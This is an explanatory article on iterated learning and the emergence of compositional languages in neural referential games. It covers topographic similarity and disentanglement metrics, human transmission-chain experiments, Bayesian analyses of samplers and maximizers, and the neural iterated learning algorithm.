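# Iterated learning and the emergence of compositional languages in referential games

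## The referential game and what makes a language compositional

Emergent communication is a field of machine learning in which neural networks, called agents, develop their own code by cooperating on a task. The agents start with random parameters and no predefined words. They exchange strings of arbitrary symbols and adjust their parameters according to whether the task succeeded. The resulting mapping from objects to messages is an emergent language. Researchers build such systems partly to study how human language might have arisen, since no record of its early stages survives, and partly in the hope of creating machines that can communicate about things they have not encountered before.

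Human languages are compositional. Someone who knows the words "blue", "red", "box" and "circle" can name a red circle without having heard the phrase, because each word contributes the same meaning wherever it appears. Emergent languages mostly lack this property. They usually work as codes but have little visible structure. Iterated learning is one proposed remedy. The term comes from research on the evolution of human language, where it means that each learner learns from the output of an earlier learner. With neural agents, the experimenter periodically replaces trained agents with untrained ones and trains the new agents for a while on their predecessors' messages. Over many such generations, the code tends to become more compositional. Researchers disagree about why this happens and how useful the resulting structure is.

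### One round of the game

Most of this work uses some version of a referential game, which is a cooperative game between a speaker and a listener. The speaker sees a target object and sends a message, which the listener must use to pick out or reconstruct the target. The idea goes back to the signalling games in the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). This section describes the version that Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) used in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* as the basis for a well-known neural form of iterated learning.

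An object has $N_a$ attributes, each with $N_v$ possible values. Two attributes (colour and shape) with eight values each make 64 objects. The program writes each attribute as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place that stands for the value, and joins the lists end to end. The agents therefore receive a blue box as sixteen numbers, two of which are 1. Every colour is equally far from every other in this encoding, so cyan is no closer to blue than to red. The encoding already separates the attributes for the agents, which a photograph would not do.

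At the start of each round, the program draws a target at random and shows it to the speaker. The speaker sends a message with a fixed length of $N_L$ symbols from a vocabulary $V$. The symbols have no meaning at the outset, though papers print them as letters or digits. The listener receives the message together with $c$ different candidate objects, one of which is the target, and chooses one. Both agents get a reward of 1 if the choice is right and 0 otherwise. The program shuffles the objects and draws new candidates every round, so the agents cannot win by learning the order of presentation.

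The number of candidates affects how much the speaker must convey for the pair to succeed. Suppose the speaker names only the colour in the 64-object world. With one distractor, the listener has to guess only when the distractor shares the target's colour, which happens one time in nine, and half of those guesses are right. The pair therefore succeeds in 94% of rounds without ever mentioning shape. With thirty candidates, the same code succeeds in about 27%. Ren and colleagues ran the game with between 2 and 30 candidates.

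Some studies don't show the listener any candidates. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) have the listener reconstruct the target by giving a value for every attribute. They chose this partly because the languages that emerge in the picking game are sensitive to the number and distribution of distractors.

### The agents and how they learn

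The speaker and listener are separate networks. The speaker's encoder, a small stack of layers, turns the object's vector into an internal vector. A recurrent network then takes this vector and produces the message. Recurrent networks process a sequence one element at a time and keep a memory as they go; Ren and colleagues use a common type called an LSTM. At each position in the message, the network produces a probability for every symbol in the vocabulary, and the speaker draws one. The listener's recurrent network condenses the message into a vector, and its encoder turns each candidate into a vector of the same size. The dot product of the two vectors is the candidate's score, and the listener is more likely to choose a candidate with a higher score.

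Training is awkward because of the message in the middle. Ordinarily one trains a neural network by computing how a tiny change in each parameter would change the error, then moving every parameter a little in the helpful direction. That calculation breaks off at a discrete symbol: there is no tiny change between *a* and *b*. So the listener's error cannot flow back into the speaker, and most studies turn to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that needs only a score at the end of the round. It belongs to the family of policy-gradient methods, where "policy" means the probabilities with which an agent picks its actions. For the speaker, with parameters $\theta_A$, the update follows

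$$\nabla_{\theta_A} J = \mathbb{E}\big[R \,\nabla \log p_A(m \mid x)\big] + \lambda_A \nabla H\big[p_A(m \mid x)\big].$$

Here $J$ is the objective, $R$ the reward and $p_A(m \mid x)$ the probability that the speaker sends message $m$ for object $x$. The gradient $\nabla \log p_A(m \mid x)$ is the direction in which to shift the parameters to make the message just sent more likely. Multiplying by the reward means that the parameters shift only after a success. Over thousands of rounds, messages that happened to work replace the others. The listener's update has the same form, with its choice of candidate in place of the message.

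The second term is the entropy bonus, weighted by $\lambda_A$. Entropy, $H$, is high when the speaker spreads its probability over many messages and zero when it always sends the same one. Without a term like this, the agents may settle on the first messages that were rewarded and stop exploring. *Language Evolution with Deep Learning* (Rita, Michel and colleagues, 2024) describes a second common aid, which is to subtract a baseline from the reward, usually the average reward in the current batch of games. This makes the estimates less noisy without biasing them.

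Chaabouni and colleagues instead use REINFORCE only for the speaker and train the listener directly on its errors, since the right answer is known. Another method replaces the discrete choice of symbol with a smooth approximation, so the listener's error can also train the speaker. Rita and colleagues consider this less realistic, as if the two agents were mentally connected.

None of these objectives includes a term for structure. One could add a bonus for compositional messages, but Rita and colleagues advise against it because the features of the language should emerge from solving the task rather than be imposed by the designer.

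### A world with four objects

The later distinctions are easiest to see in a small example. Smith, Tamariz and Kirby (2013) used this one in *Linguistic structure is an evolutionary trade-off between simplicity and expressivity*, and Ren and colleagues adopted it. Two colours and two shapes give four objects, and the possible messages are aa, ab, ba and bb. A language assigns one message to each object. With four choices for each of four objects, there are $4^4 = 256$ languages.

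In 24 of these (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), every object has its own message, so the language is unambiguous. A language is compositional if each part of a message stands for one attribute of the object, whatever the other attributes are. Eight of the 24 are compositional, because there are two ways to choose which position carries colour, two ways to assign *a* and *b* to the colours, and two ways to assign them to the shapes. Ren and colleagues class the other 16 as holistic, meaning that each object has its own message but parts of messages have no consistent link to attributes. In the remaining 232 languages, at least two objects share a message. These are degenerate in the broad sense, but Ren and colleagues use the word only for the 4 languages that have the same message for every object.

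| Object | Compositional | Holistic | Degenerate (colour only) | Degenerate (complete) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue box | aa | ba | aa | aa |
| red box | ba | aa | bb | aa |
| blue circle | ab | ab | aa | aa |
| red circle | bb | bb | bb | aa |

The "holistic" language in the second column is still partly regular. Its last letter gives the shape, *a* for boxes and *b* for circles, and only its first letter is irregular. All sixteen holistic languages have a regular position, because an unambiguous code with two letters and two positions must have at least one. Smith and colleagues ran into the same difficulty and dealt with it by requiring the first letter to express the first attribute. This leaves 4 compositional languages instead of 8 and classifies a perfectly regular language as holistic if it names the attributes in the other order. Larger worlds do not have this problem, because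 a code can be irregular in every position.

### Topographic similarity, worked by hand

Researchers usually compare languages too big to inspect by their topographic similarity, written ρ, which is based on the idea that similar objects get similar messages in a compositional language. Some papers, including Ren and colleagues', call it topological similarity. Later work traces the metric to Brighton and Kirby's *Understanding Linguistic Evolution by Visualizing the Emergence of Topographic Mappings* (2006), and *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) describes it as the most popular metric for compositionality.

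For every pair of objects (four objects make six pairs), one measures the distance between the objects and the distance between their messages, then computes the correlation between the two lists of distances. The distance between objects can be the number of attributes on which they differ. The standard distance between messages is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other.

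| Pair | Attributes that differ | Compositional | Holistic | Colour only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue box, red box | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| blue box, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| blue box, red circle | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| red box, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| red box, red circle | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| blue circle, red circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For the compositional language the message distances equal the object distances in every row, so ρ = 1.

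For the holistic language, both columns have a mean of 4/3. The object distances deviate from it by −1/3, −1/3, 2/3, 2/3, −1/3, −1/3 and the message distances by −1/3, 2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 2/3, −1/3. Multiplying these deviations row by row and adding the products gives 1/9 − 2/9 − 2/9 − 2/9 − 2/9 + 1/9 = −2/3. The squared deviations add up to 4/3 in each column, so the correlation is (−2/3) ÷ (4/3) = −0.5. Ranking the distances first, as many papers do, gives the same correlation here because each column has only two different values.

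Ren and colleagues print 0.5 for this language, but the arithmetic gives −0.5, as it does for each of the other fifteen holistic languages. The printed figure looks like a slip. Their object distance, negative cosine similarity, does not explain the difference. It is −0.5 for objects that share an attribute and 0 for objects that share none, which only rescales the distances 1 and 2. Using −0.5 does not weaken their argument, since a lower value for holistic languages widens the gap between them and compositional ones.

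ρ is more troublesome for degenerate languages. When every object has the same message, all the message distances are zero and ρ is undefined. For the colour-only language, the message distances also average 4/3, the products of the deviations add up to 4/3, and the squared deviations add up to 4/3 for objects and 16/3 for messages, so ρ = (4/3) ÷ (8/3) = 0.5. This language gives a box and a circle of the same colour the same message, yet it scores one point higher than a code that names all four objects. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that degenerate languages can outscore holistic ones. ρ therefore means little unless one also knows how well the agents play.

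### Why success alone rarely finds a compositional language

Every unambiguous language earns full reward, structured or not, and most of them are not structured. Ren and colleagues give formulas for how lopsided the numbers are. Write $N = N_v^{N_a}$ for the number of objects and $M = |V|^{N_L}$ for the number of possible messages. Then

$$\text{all languages} = M^N, \qquad \text{unambiguous} = \frac{M!}{(M-N)!},$$

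$$\text{compositional} = \frac{N_L!}{(N_L-N_a)!}\left(\frac{|V|!}{(|V|-N_v)!}\right)^{N_a}.$$

The first factor of the last formula counts the ways to give each attribute its own position, and the bracket counts the ways to give each value of an attribute its own symbol. In the four-object world, the formula gives 2 × 2² = 8, as before.

With 8 colours, 8 shapes, 8 symbols and 2 positions, there are 64 objects and exactly 64 messages. There are 2 × (8!)² ≈ 3.3 billion compositional languages and 64! ≈ 10⁸⁹ unambiguous ones. An unambiguous language picked uniformly at random therefore has about a 3 in 10⁸⁰ chance of being compositional, compared with one in three in the four-object world.

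This argument counts the possible solutions, but a network under training does not choose among them at random. If it did, the average ρ would be zero. (In the small world, eight languages at 1 and sixteen at −0.5 cancel exactly.) Measured values are somewhat higher. In Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018), *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, agents that could send at most 2, 5 or 10 symbols reached training accuracies of 92.0%, 98.2% and 98.5%, with ρ at 0.13, 0.16 and 0.26. The networks evidently have some inductive bias towards structure, meaning that they favour structured solutions over others that fit the data equally well, but this bias is weak on its own. Ren and colleagues print the final language of one run without any resets, with ρ = 0.23. They describe it as almost unambiguous, though it has only 44 different messages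 for 64 objects and uses "db" for a brown circle, star, diamond and capsule. The agents still played well with it.

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) gave an early statement of the problem in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*. Several groups had just reported that agents rewarded only for success invent interpretable, often compositional codes, and Kottur and colleagues investigated when this happens. Their game is a two-way variant of the one above. An answering agent sees an object with a colour, a style and a shape, each of which has four possible values, giving 64 objects in all. A questioning agent cannot see the object but has to report two of its attributes, for instance colour and shape. The agents exchange single symbols over two rounds, and then the questioner guesses. Both agents receive +1 for a correct guess and −10 for a wrong one. The researchers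 held back a fifth of the objects for testing.

With 64 symbols each, the two agents reached 100% accuracy on the training objects because the answering agent ignored the question and sent a pair of symbols unique to the object, which the questioner looked up as if in a codebook. The codebook had no entries for objects outside training, and on those the questioner got both attributes right 25.6% of the time.

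Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabularies to what seems the natural size, 3 symbols for the questioner (one per attribute) and 12 for the answerer (one per value). Training accuracy was again 100%, but the code was still not compositional. The questioner encoded the whole task in its first symbol, and the answerer's two symbols identified a pair of values only in combination, so the second meant nothing without the first. Accuracy on unseen objects was 38.5%.

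Single symbols acquired stable meanings only in a third setting, where the answerer had 4 symbols and no memory of the previous round, so it had to treat each question by itself. A symbol such as 1 now meant blue whenever the question was about colour, and accuracy on unseen objects rose to 74.4%. Vocabulary and memory changed together, so it is unclear which caused the improvement, and the test set had only about thirteen objects. But the first two settings are enough to show that agents can earn full reward with very different kinds of code. The remedy was also specific to this game, since someone had to look at how the agents were cheating and close that loophole. Iterated learning instead leaves the channel as it is and changes who learns from whom.

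### Two narrower measures

Edit distance measures how much two messages resemble each other, but not in what way. Chaabouni and colleagues therefore proposed two stricter measures, each for one way a language can be compositional.

Positional disentanglement (posdis) is high when each position in the message is informative about one attribute only, as in "yellow triangle", where the first word gives the colour and the second the shape. For a message of length $c_{len}$,

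$$\text{posdis} = \frac{1}{c_{len}} \sum_{j=1}^{c_{len}} \frac{I(s_j; a_1^j) - I(s_j; a_2^j)}{H(s_j)}.$$

$I(s_j; a)$ is the mutual information between the symbol in position $j$ and attribute $a$, which measures how much knowing the symbol reduces uncertainty about the attribute. Position $j$ is most informative about attribute $a_1^j$ and second most informative about $a_2^j$. Dividing by the position's entropy, $H(s_j)$, scales the result so that its maximum is 1. Positions that never vary do not count.

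The compositional language of the four-object world has a posdis of 1. In the holistic language, the second letter carries one bit about shape and none about colour, so that position scores 1. The first letter alone carries no information about either attribute, so it scores 0, and posdis is 0.5. The same language had ρ = −0.5. The colour-only language also has a posdis of 1, because both its letters are informative only about colour and posdis does not penalise a language for leaving out an attribute. Chaabouni and colleagues avoid this problem by analysing only runs with more than 99.9% training accuracy.

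Posdis also misses languages in which order is free, as in "cats and dogs" and "dogs and cats". Bag-of-symbols disentanglement (bosdis) is designed for these. It uses the same formula, but replaces the symbol in a given position with the number of times a given symbol occurs in the message, and averages over the vocabulary. Bosdis, in turn, can miss languages that rely on order. In the compositional language above, *a* means blue in first position and box in second, so the number of *a*'s is equally informative about colour and shape. The difference in the formula is therefore zero, and bosdis is 0 even though the language is perfectly compositional.

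Chaabouni and colleagues built three miniature languages, all unambiguous, to show that measures of compositionality can give the same language different scores. Each language uses three-symbol messages to describe inputs with two attributes, each of which has four possible values.

| Language | ρ | posdis | bosdis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attribute takes two positions, second takes one | 0.82 | 1 | 0.42 |
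| Mostly fixed positions, with exceptions | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Separate symbols for each attribute, in any order | 0.75 | 0.43 | 1 |

The first language is entirely regular, and its ρ is reduced only because it uses two symbols for one attribute. The other two have the same ρ but little else in common.

The measures agree little better in trained agents. Across all successful runs in Chaabouni and colleagues' simulations, the correlation was 0.08 between ρ and posdis, 0.38 between ρ and bosdis, and 0.31 between posdis and bosdis. Both ρ and bosdis also fell as the experimenters gave the agents more possible messages. This is a defect, because a measure of structure should not depend much on how many messages are available.

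*Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) points out that synonyms and words with several meanings lower both ρ and posdis, although human languages have many of both and are still compositional. On this view, a high score is good evidence of structure, but a low score is only weak evidence against it. *Concept-Best-Matching* (2024) objects that ρ gives no mapping between words and concepts, so someone who knows that a language scores 0.9 may still be unable to translate any of it. Other researchers measure the length of the shortest description of the language, or ignore the messages and measure held-out accuracy, which is success on attribute combinations never seen in training. Researchers disagree about whether held-out accuracy tracks structure at all.

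Measures with the same name can be calculated differently. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) reports ρ, posdis and bosdis together, but its posdis divides by the largest mutual information instead of the entropy, as in the 2020 formula. A position that is mostly noise but carries a little information about one attribute scores close to 0 under the 2020 formula and close to 1 under the newer one.

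## Iterated learning in people and simple simulations

The linguists who introduced iterated learning wanted to know whether natural selection was needed to explain compositionality. Compositionality seems well suited to conveying new meanings, so natural selection may have built it into the human brain. But people also learn their language from other people, who learned it the same way. From the late 1990s, several researchers wrote simulations to find out how much structure this cultural process could produce without biological evolution.

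### The transmission bottleneck

Kirby (2001), in *Spontaneous evolution of linguistic structure*, described one such simulation, the iterated learning model. It starts with a set of meanings and a language without structure. In a typical version, each meaning is a list of attribute values, like the objects in a referential game, and the first language pairs meanings with random strings. A learner sees some of the pairs and forms a hypothesis about the whole language. It then produces strings for meanings, including some it never saw, and an untrained learner receives some of the resulting pairs as its only data. This repeats for many generations. Structure appeared even though the agents were not rewarded for understanding each other. Kirby measured their success at communicating only to report it.

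The explanation is the transmission bottleneck, the limit on how much of the language each learner sees. In the world of two colours and two shapes, a learner of the compositional language might see only that a blue box is "aa", a red box "ba" and a blue circle "ab". By comparing these, it can work out that a red circle must be "bb". A learner of a holistic language might see "ba" for the blue box, "aa" for the red box and "ab" for the blue circle, but it can't infer from these that the red circle is "bb". If it decides that red things begin with *a*, it will call the red circle "ab", and "bb" will disappear from the language.

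The difference grows with the number of objects. In the world of eight colours and eight shapes, suppose each learner sees a random half of the 64 objects. A word that has nothing in common with other words reaches the next learner only if its object is in that half, so its chance of lasting ten generations is 1 in 1,024. A compositional language needs every colour and shape to appear among the 32 examples, which happens for more than 96% of learners. The bottleneck can also be too narrow for any language. A learner who sees 16 objects misses more than one of the sixteen colours and shapes on average, so even a perfectly regular language loses words.

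The simulations behaved in much this way. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, reports that compositionality evolved faster when learners saw less data, up to a limit. Regularity starts by accident, when a few random strings happen to share a letter and their meanings share an attribute. A learner who picks up on this extends the pattern to meanings it hasn't seen, so the next learner has more examples of it.

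Some simulated learners stored examples, some induced grammars, and some, such as Kirby and Hurford's, used small neural networks. In Brighton (2002), *Compositional syntax from cultural transmission*, learners preferred the hypothesis with the shortest description. Early in a chain, that hypothesis was a large, tangled set of rules that could not express some meanings. By the end, it was compact and covered every meaning, with a separate substring for each attribute. Brighton concluded that the learner's make-up alone cannot explain compositionality, which comes from many generations of learning from sparse data.

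The work above treats all meanings as equally frequent, but people talk about some things far more than others. *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of unequal frequencies. Its agents are neural networks that learn by imitation, without a game. Meanings and signals are both 16-bit strings, so there are 65,536 possible meanings. Each pupil learns from 320 of its tutor's meaning-signal pairs, less than half a percent of the language. It also practises on 480 meanings without signals, encoding each one into a signal and decoding it again. When all meanings were equally frequent, the languages became compositional, unambiguous and stable within about 20 generations.

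De Ponte and colleagues then made the frequency of each meaning inversely proportional to its rank, so the most common meaning accounted for about one draw in twelve. The languages still became compositional, but the signals for the most common meanings changed more slowly. Learners saw those meanings often enough to memorize their signals, and a signal that every learner sees can stay irregular. Similarly, the very common English verb "be" has irregular forms such as "am", "were" and "are", while a rarer verb like "research" is regular. The comparison is loose, because even the most common meanings in the simulation became almost fully regular late in the chains.

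Skewing the frequencies of individual bits had a very different effect. The most frequent bit was 1 in half of the meanings, the next in a quarter, and so on down to about 3% for the last. Pupils almost never reproduced their tutors' signals exactly, and compositionality fluctuated around 0.4, though the most common bits did get reliable signals. De Ponte and colleagues conclude that frequency supports structure only when it applies to units that learners can acquire whole. They also suggest a simpler cause, that pupils have little reason to encode a bit that is nearly always 0. The last bit is 1 in only about ten of 320 examples. Their measure of stability is also strict, since one wrong bit out of 16 counts as a failure to transmit the signal.

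### Chains of people

Simulated learners have whatever biases their programmers give them, so it was an open question whether people would behave the same way. Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, recruited 80 students to learn an "alien" language with labels for 27 pictures, which combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement. The first language in each chain consisted of random strings of two to four syllables.

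Each participant trained on 14 of the 27 pictures over three rounds, seeing each of the 14 twice per round, and then typed a label for each of the 27. These 27 labels became the language of the next participant, who saw a new random selection of 14. There were four chains of ten people. Nobody knew that the labels came from another participant, and many did not realise that the test included pictures they had never seen. They were trying to copy the language, so any improvement was unintended.

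The languages became much easier to learn. Kirby and colleagues measured the error between successive generations as the average edit distance between the old label and the new one, scaled so that 0 means identical and 1 completely different. This error fell by 0.75 on average. Towards the end of some chains, participants reproduced all 27 labels perfectly after seeing about half of them. They could do this because the languages had lost most of their words. One chain went from 27 words to 2, and the others to 4 or 5.

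The loss of words was systematic. In one of the later languages, "tuge" meant anything that moved horizontally and "poi" anything that spiralled, while bouncing objects had three different names according to their shape. A learner can reconstruct such a language from half of the pictures, which would be impossible if "tuge" named a random set of them. One participant explained that "color is not important to these aliens". These languages are degenerate in the broad sense and would be of limited use for telling a red square from a blue one.

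In a second experiment with four new chains, Kirby and colleagues removed ambiguity from the training data. When several pictures a participant was about to see shared a label, the researchers kept one at random and withheld the others. Participants did the same task as before and could not notice the change. The table gives the number of different words in each chain, all of which started with 27.

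| | Generation 1 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 17, 17, 24, 23 | 4, 6, 5, 11 | 2, 4, 5, 4 |
| With the filter | 23, 26, 11, 19 | 21, 16, 17, 17 | 16, 12, 12, 23 |

Transmission error fell again, by 0.43, and some of the languages became compositional. By the ninth generation of one chain, every label but one ("renana" for a bouncing red circle) consisted of a part for the colour, a part for the shape and a part for the movement.

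Kirby and colleagues measured structure with the same correlation as topographic similarity, expressed as the number of standard deviations above the average of 1,000 random reshufflings of the labels. This score rose by 5.6 on average without the filter and by 6.8 with it, so it does not distinguish a language with five words from one that spells out every attribute. The chains with the filter also varied widely (the standard deviation of the increase was 5.4), and their final languages still had only 12 to 23 words for 27 pictures. Four chains is a small sample, but a 2018 review, *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*, cites a later replication by Beckner and colleagues that had more statistical power and found the same gradual growth of compositional structure.

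All the participants already spoke a compositional language and may simply have carried its patterns over to the new one. Kirby and colleagues reply that if this were the full explanation, the chains without the filter would not have collapsed into a handful of words. That is a fair reply, but once the filter prevented that collapse, the participants' own language could still have led them to prefer compositional labels to some other kind of regularity.

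### Learnable and expressive

The filter stood in for a natural pressure against ambiguous words, which cause misunderstandings when people use them. Kirby, Tamariz, Cornish and Smith (2015) replaced it with real communication. Each generation was now a pair of people who learned the same language and then played a referential game over networked computers. They took turns as director and matcher, and the director had to send a label from which the matcher could pick out the right scene among several. The labels that one of the two used last became the training data for the next pair. The twelve scenes combined three shapes with four textures.

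These chains produced compositional languages, in which the beginning of a label gave the shape and the end gave the texture, or the other way round. In another version, the same two people played for the whole experiment, with no new learners. Their language started out holistic, with a different random string for each scene. This already worked perfectly well for them, and the language hardly changed. Transmission without communication, as in the 2008 chains without the filter, led to languages with few words.

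Kirby concludes that compositional structure results from two pressures together. Learning favours compressible languages, in which a short description covers all the words. Communication favours expressive languages, which distinguish between the things people want to talk about. In a world of eight colours and eight shapes, a learner has to memorise one word for a completely degenerate language, 16 parts for a compositional one and 64 words for a holistic one. The compositional language requires the least memorisation of those that give every object its own name.

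The pressure towards simplicity also appears in tasks without words. Tamariz and Kirby had chains of participants reproduce an abstract drawing. Some could look at the original while they drew, and others had to draw from memory. Over the generations, the drawings in the memory chains became simpler, as measured by how small a compression program could make the scanned files, while the copied drawings stayed as complex as the original. Cornish, Smith and Kirby asked people to repeat 60 sequences of coloured lights, one at a time, as in the game "Simon". The sequences came to share chunks, which made them easier for later participants to repeat. New participants found a set harder to repeat if it mixed sequences from several chains.

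Whether compositionality requires new learners is less certain. In an experiment by Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019), groups of four people communicated in changing pairs, and compositional languages emerged even though no one was replaced. Perhaps this is because each person had to adapt to three partners, and one regular language is easier to share than several private ones. Either way, the 2015 pairs developed holistic languages when neither person had anyone else to accommodate, so their results don't show that replacing people is the only way to get a compositional language.

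### What a chain does to its learners' biases

The early simulations are also open to the objection that the programmers may have built compositionality into the learning algorithms, in which case the chain of learners only brings it out. Kirby replies that very different algorithms gave similar results and that the size of the bottleneck mattered, but he concedes that it is hard to say what each algorithm builds in. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, avoided this problem by studying learners whose inductive bias is stated explicitly as numbers.

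A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, $P(h)$, which is a probability for every possible language $h$ before it has seen any data. The higher a language's prior, the less evidence the learner needs in order to adopt it. The prior need not be innate or specific to language, and it can reflect something as general as a limited memory. After seeing data $d$, the learner computes the posterior probability of each language with Bayes' rule:

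$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}.$$

Here $P(d \mid h)$ is the probability that a speaker of $h$ would produce the data $d$, and $P(d)$ is the average of this probability over all languages, weighted by the prior. The learner must then choose one language. A sampler chooses each language with probability equal to its posterior, while a maximizer always chooses the language with the highest posterior.

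Griffiths and Kalish proved that chains of samplers converge to the prior. Suppose that the language of one generation is already distributed according to the prior. Then the next learner sees data $d$ with probability $P(d)$, and the probability that it adopts a particular language $i$ is

$$\sum_d P(i \mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d P(d \mid i)\,P(i) = P(i)\sum_d P(d \mid i) = P(i).$$

The first step is Bayes' rule with $P(d)$ moved to the other side, and the last sum equals 1 because a speaker of $i$ must produce some data. The next generation's languages therefore also follow the prior. The chain converges to the prior from any starting language, as long as learners can eventually pass from every language to every other and do not cycle between them with a fixed period. Intuitively, the influence of the first language fades while the prior acts on every generation.

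This fits poorly with the account of the bottleneck above. If learners are samplers, the chain converges to the prior however much data each learner sees, though the amount can change how quickly it does so. In the long run, a chain of samplers would favour compositional languages only as much as each learner did before seeing any data.

Maximizers behave differently, and Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with a world of two languages, L1 and L2. Suppose that every learner gives L1 a prior of 60% and sees one labelled object from its predecessor, and that the two languages label every object differently. Each label then matches only one language, and speakers mistakenly use the other language's label at a rate $\varepsilon$.

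With an error rate of 10%, a sampler's posterior for L1 is 0.54/0.58, or 93%, after a label that points to L1, and 0.06/0.42, or 14%, after a label that points to L2. The successor of an L1 speaker therefore ends up with L2 with probability 0.9 × 0.069 + 0.1 × 0.857 ≈ 0.148, and the successor of an L2 speaker ends up with L1 with probability 0.1 × 0.931 + 0.9 × 0.143 ≈ 0.222. In the long run, the share of L1 is 0.222/(0.222 + 0.148) = 60%, the same as the prior. A different error rate changes both switching probabilities by the same factor, so the share stays at 60% unless the error rate is zero. In that case, every learner copies its predecessor and the chain never leaves its first language.

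A maximizer that sees a label for L1 always adopts L1. If the label is for L2, it compares $0.6\varepsilon$ with $0.4(1-\varepsilon)$ and adopts L2 if the second number is larger, which happens when the error rate is below 40%. Below that threshold, maximizers adopt whichever language the label indicates. They switch languages only when their predecessor makes a mistake, which is equally likely in both directions, so L1 ends up with a 50% share, unaffected by the prior. Between 40% and 50%, the label is too unreliable to outweigh the prior, so every learner adopts L1 and its share is 100%.

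The prior has more influence when the languages partly agree. The table also includes the case where half of the objects learners see have the same label in both languages.

| Error rate | Samplers | Maximizers, no agreement | Maximizers, half agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 50% | 95% |
| 30% | 60% | 50% | 81% |
| 40% | 60% | 78% | 89% |
| 45% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

A label that fits both languages is no evidence for either. Faced with one, a sampler adopts L1 60% of the time, while a maximizer adopts it every time, however slight its preference. This is how a weak bias becomes a strong tendency. With an error rate of 5% and half agreement, the share of L1 would be 95% for any prior above 50% and below 95%. (At an error rate of exactly 40%, the two languages tie after a label for L2 and the maximizer picks one at random, hence the odd figures in that row.)

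Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) found the same pattern with a larger set of languages that differed in how regular they were. Learners who chose the most probable language ended up with languages far more regular than their prior would suggest. The outcome was the same whether the prior preference for regularity was fairly strong or so weak that all languages had almost equal priors, so a universal feature of languages is poor evidence that learners have a strong bias toward it. For these learners, regularity grew as each generation saw fewer examples, which is the bottleneck effect that the early simulations suggested.

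It isn't clear whether people learn more like samplers or maximizers. Griffiths and Kalish point out that people often match their choices to probabilities, as samplers do. But Brighton's preference for the shortest description amounts to maximizing, and the usual way of training neural networks can be interpreted as maximizing too, although nobody writes down a network's prior. Both analyses also assume that every learner in the chain has the same biases. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* describes a result by Navarro and colleagues that the stronger biases prevailed in chains of different learners.

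The 2015 study used Bayesian learners to check that its human results did not depend on the participants' own languages. The simulated agents had four objects to name and four possible two-letter messages, and their prior favoured languages with short descriptions. The researchers measured description length by writing each language as a grammar, encoding it as compactly as they could and counting the bits. A language with a single word needs the fewest bits, a compositional language needs more, and a holistic one needs the most. When communicating, agents also avoided messages that did not distinguish the target from the other objects in view.

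Chains with new learners but no conversation ended in languages with a single word for everything, while those with conversation but no new learners ended with a different, unsystematic message for each object. Only chains with both produced compositional languages. A general preference for short descriptions, without any knowledge of an existing language, was therefore enough to reproduce what the human participants did. The simulation cannot show that the participants relied only on this preference.

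## Neural iterated learning, phase by phase

Ren and colleagues, with Kirby among them, faced two problems when they carried iterated learning over to neural networks. It was unclear whether a network has any preference for compositional languages, and it was unclear what should stand in for a learner's partial exposure to its predecessor's language. They addressed both through learning speed. They hypothesised that a network needs fewer training steps to learn a compositional language than an irregular one, so cutting the training short should favour structure. The algorithm they built on this idea, neural iterated learning (NIL), runs for 80 or 100 generations. In outline:

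```
D = random object-message pairs
repeat for each generation:
    replace speaker and listener with untrained networks

    learning phase
        I_a times: draw a pair (object, message) from D
                   train the speaker to send that message for that object
        I_b times: play the game; update the listener only

    interacting phase
        I_g times: play the game; update both agents

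    transmitting phase
        empty D
        I_s times: show the speaker an object; save its message in D
```

### Resetting and learning

Each generation begins with two randomly initialized networks. Only the stored pairs, $D$, carry over what the previous networks learned. The networks are reset because training does not push a speaker to change an irregular message that works. Ren and colleagues observed that ρ always rises early in training, with or without resets. If training continues, the network keeps fitting examples that may not be very regular. Each reset returns it to the early stage.

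The new speaker then learns from $D$. The program draws a pair at random, shows the speaker the object and adjusts the parameters to make the stored message more probable. The error it tries to reduce is the cross-entropy, which for one pair is

$$-\log p_A(m \mid x) = -\sum_{l=1}^{N_L} \log p_A(m_l \mid x, m_1, \dots, m_{l-1}).$$

The sum runs over the positions in the message, so the speaker gets a correction for every symbol. With REINFORCE, it would learn only whether the whole message had worked. In the first generation $D$ is random, so there is nothing useful to learn from it. *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2019) describes a closely related algorithm that skips the learning phase in the first generation. Its agents communicate how many objects of two kinds a bag contains.

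Without this training, every generation would start from scratch. If the amount of training, $I_a$, is too small, the speaker learns almost nothing from its predecessor, and the algorithm reduces to a single interacting phase. If it is too large, the speaker copies $D$ exactly, including its irregular messages. When Ren and colleagues trained a new speaker on a language with a low ρ, the ρ of the speaker's own messages first rose above that of the data, then fell back to it as training continued. They therefore stop training early, and they got their best results with roughly 1,000 to 2,000 pairs, which is 16 to 31 pairs on average for each of the 64 objects.

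The listener is still random. The two agents now play the referential game, and the listener learns by REINFORCE while the speaker's parameters stay fixed. The listener never sees $D$ but learns from the new speaker's messages, so it adapts to whatever regularities the new speaker has introduced without changing them.

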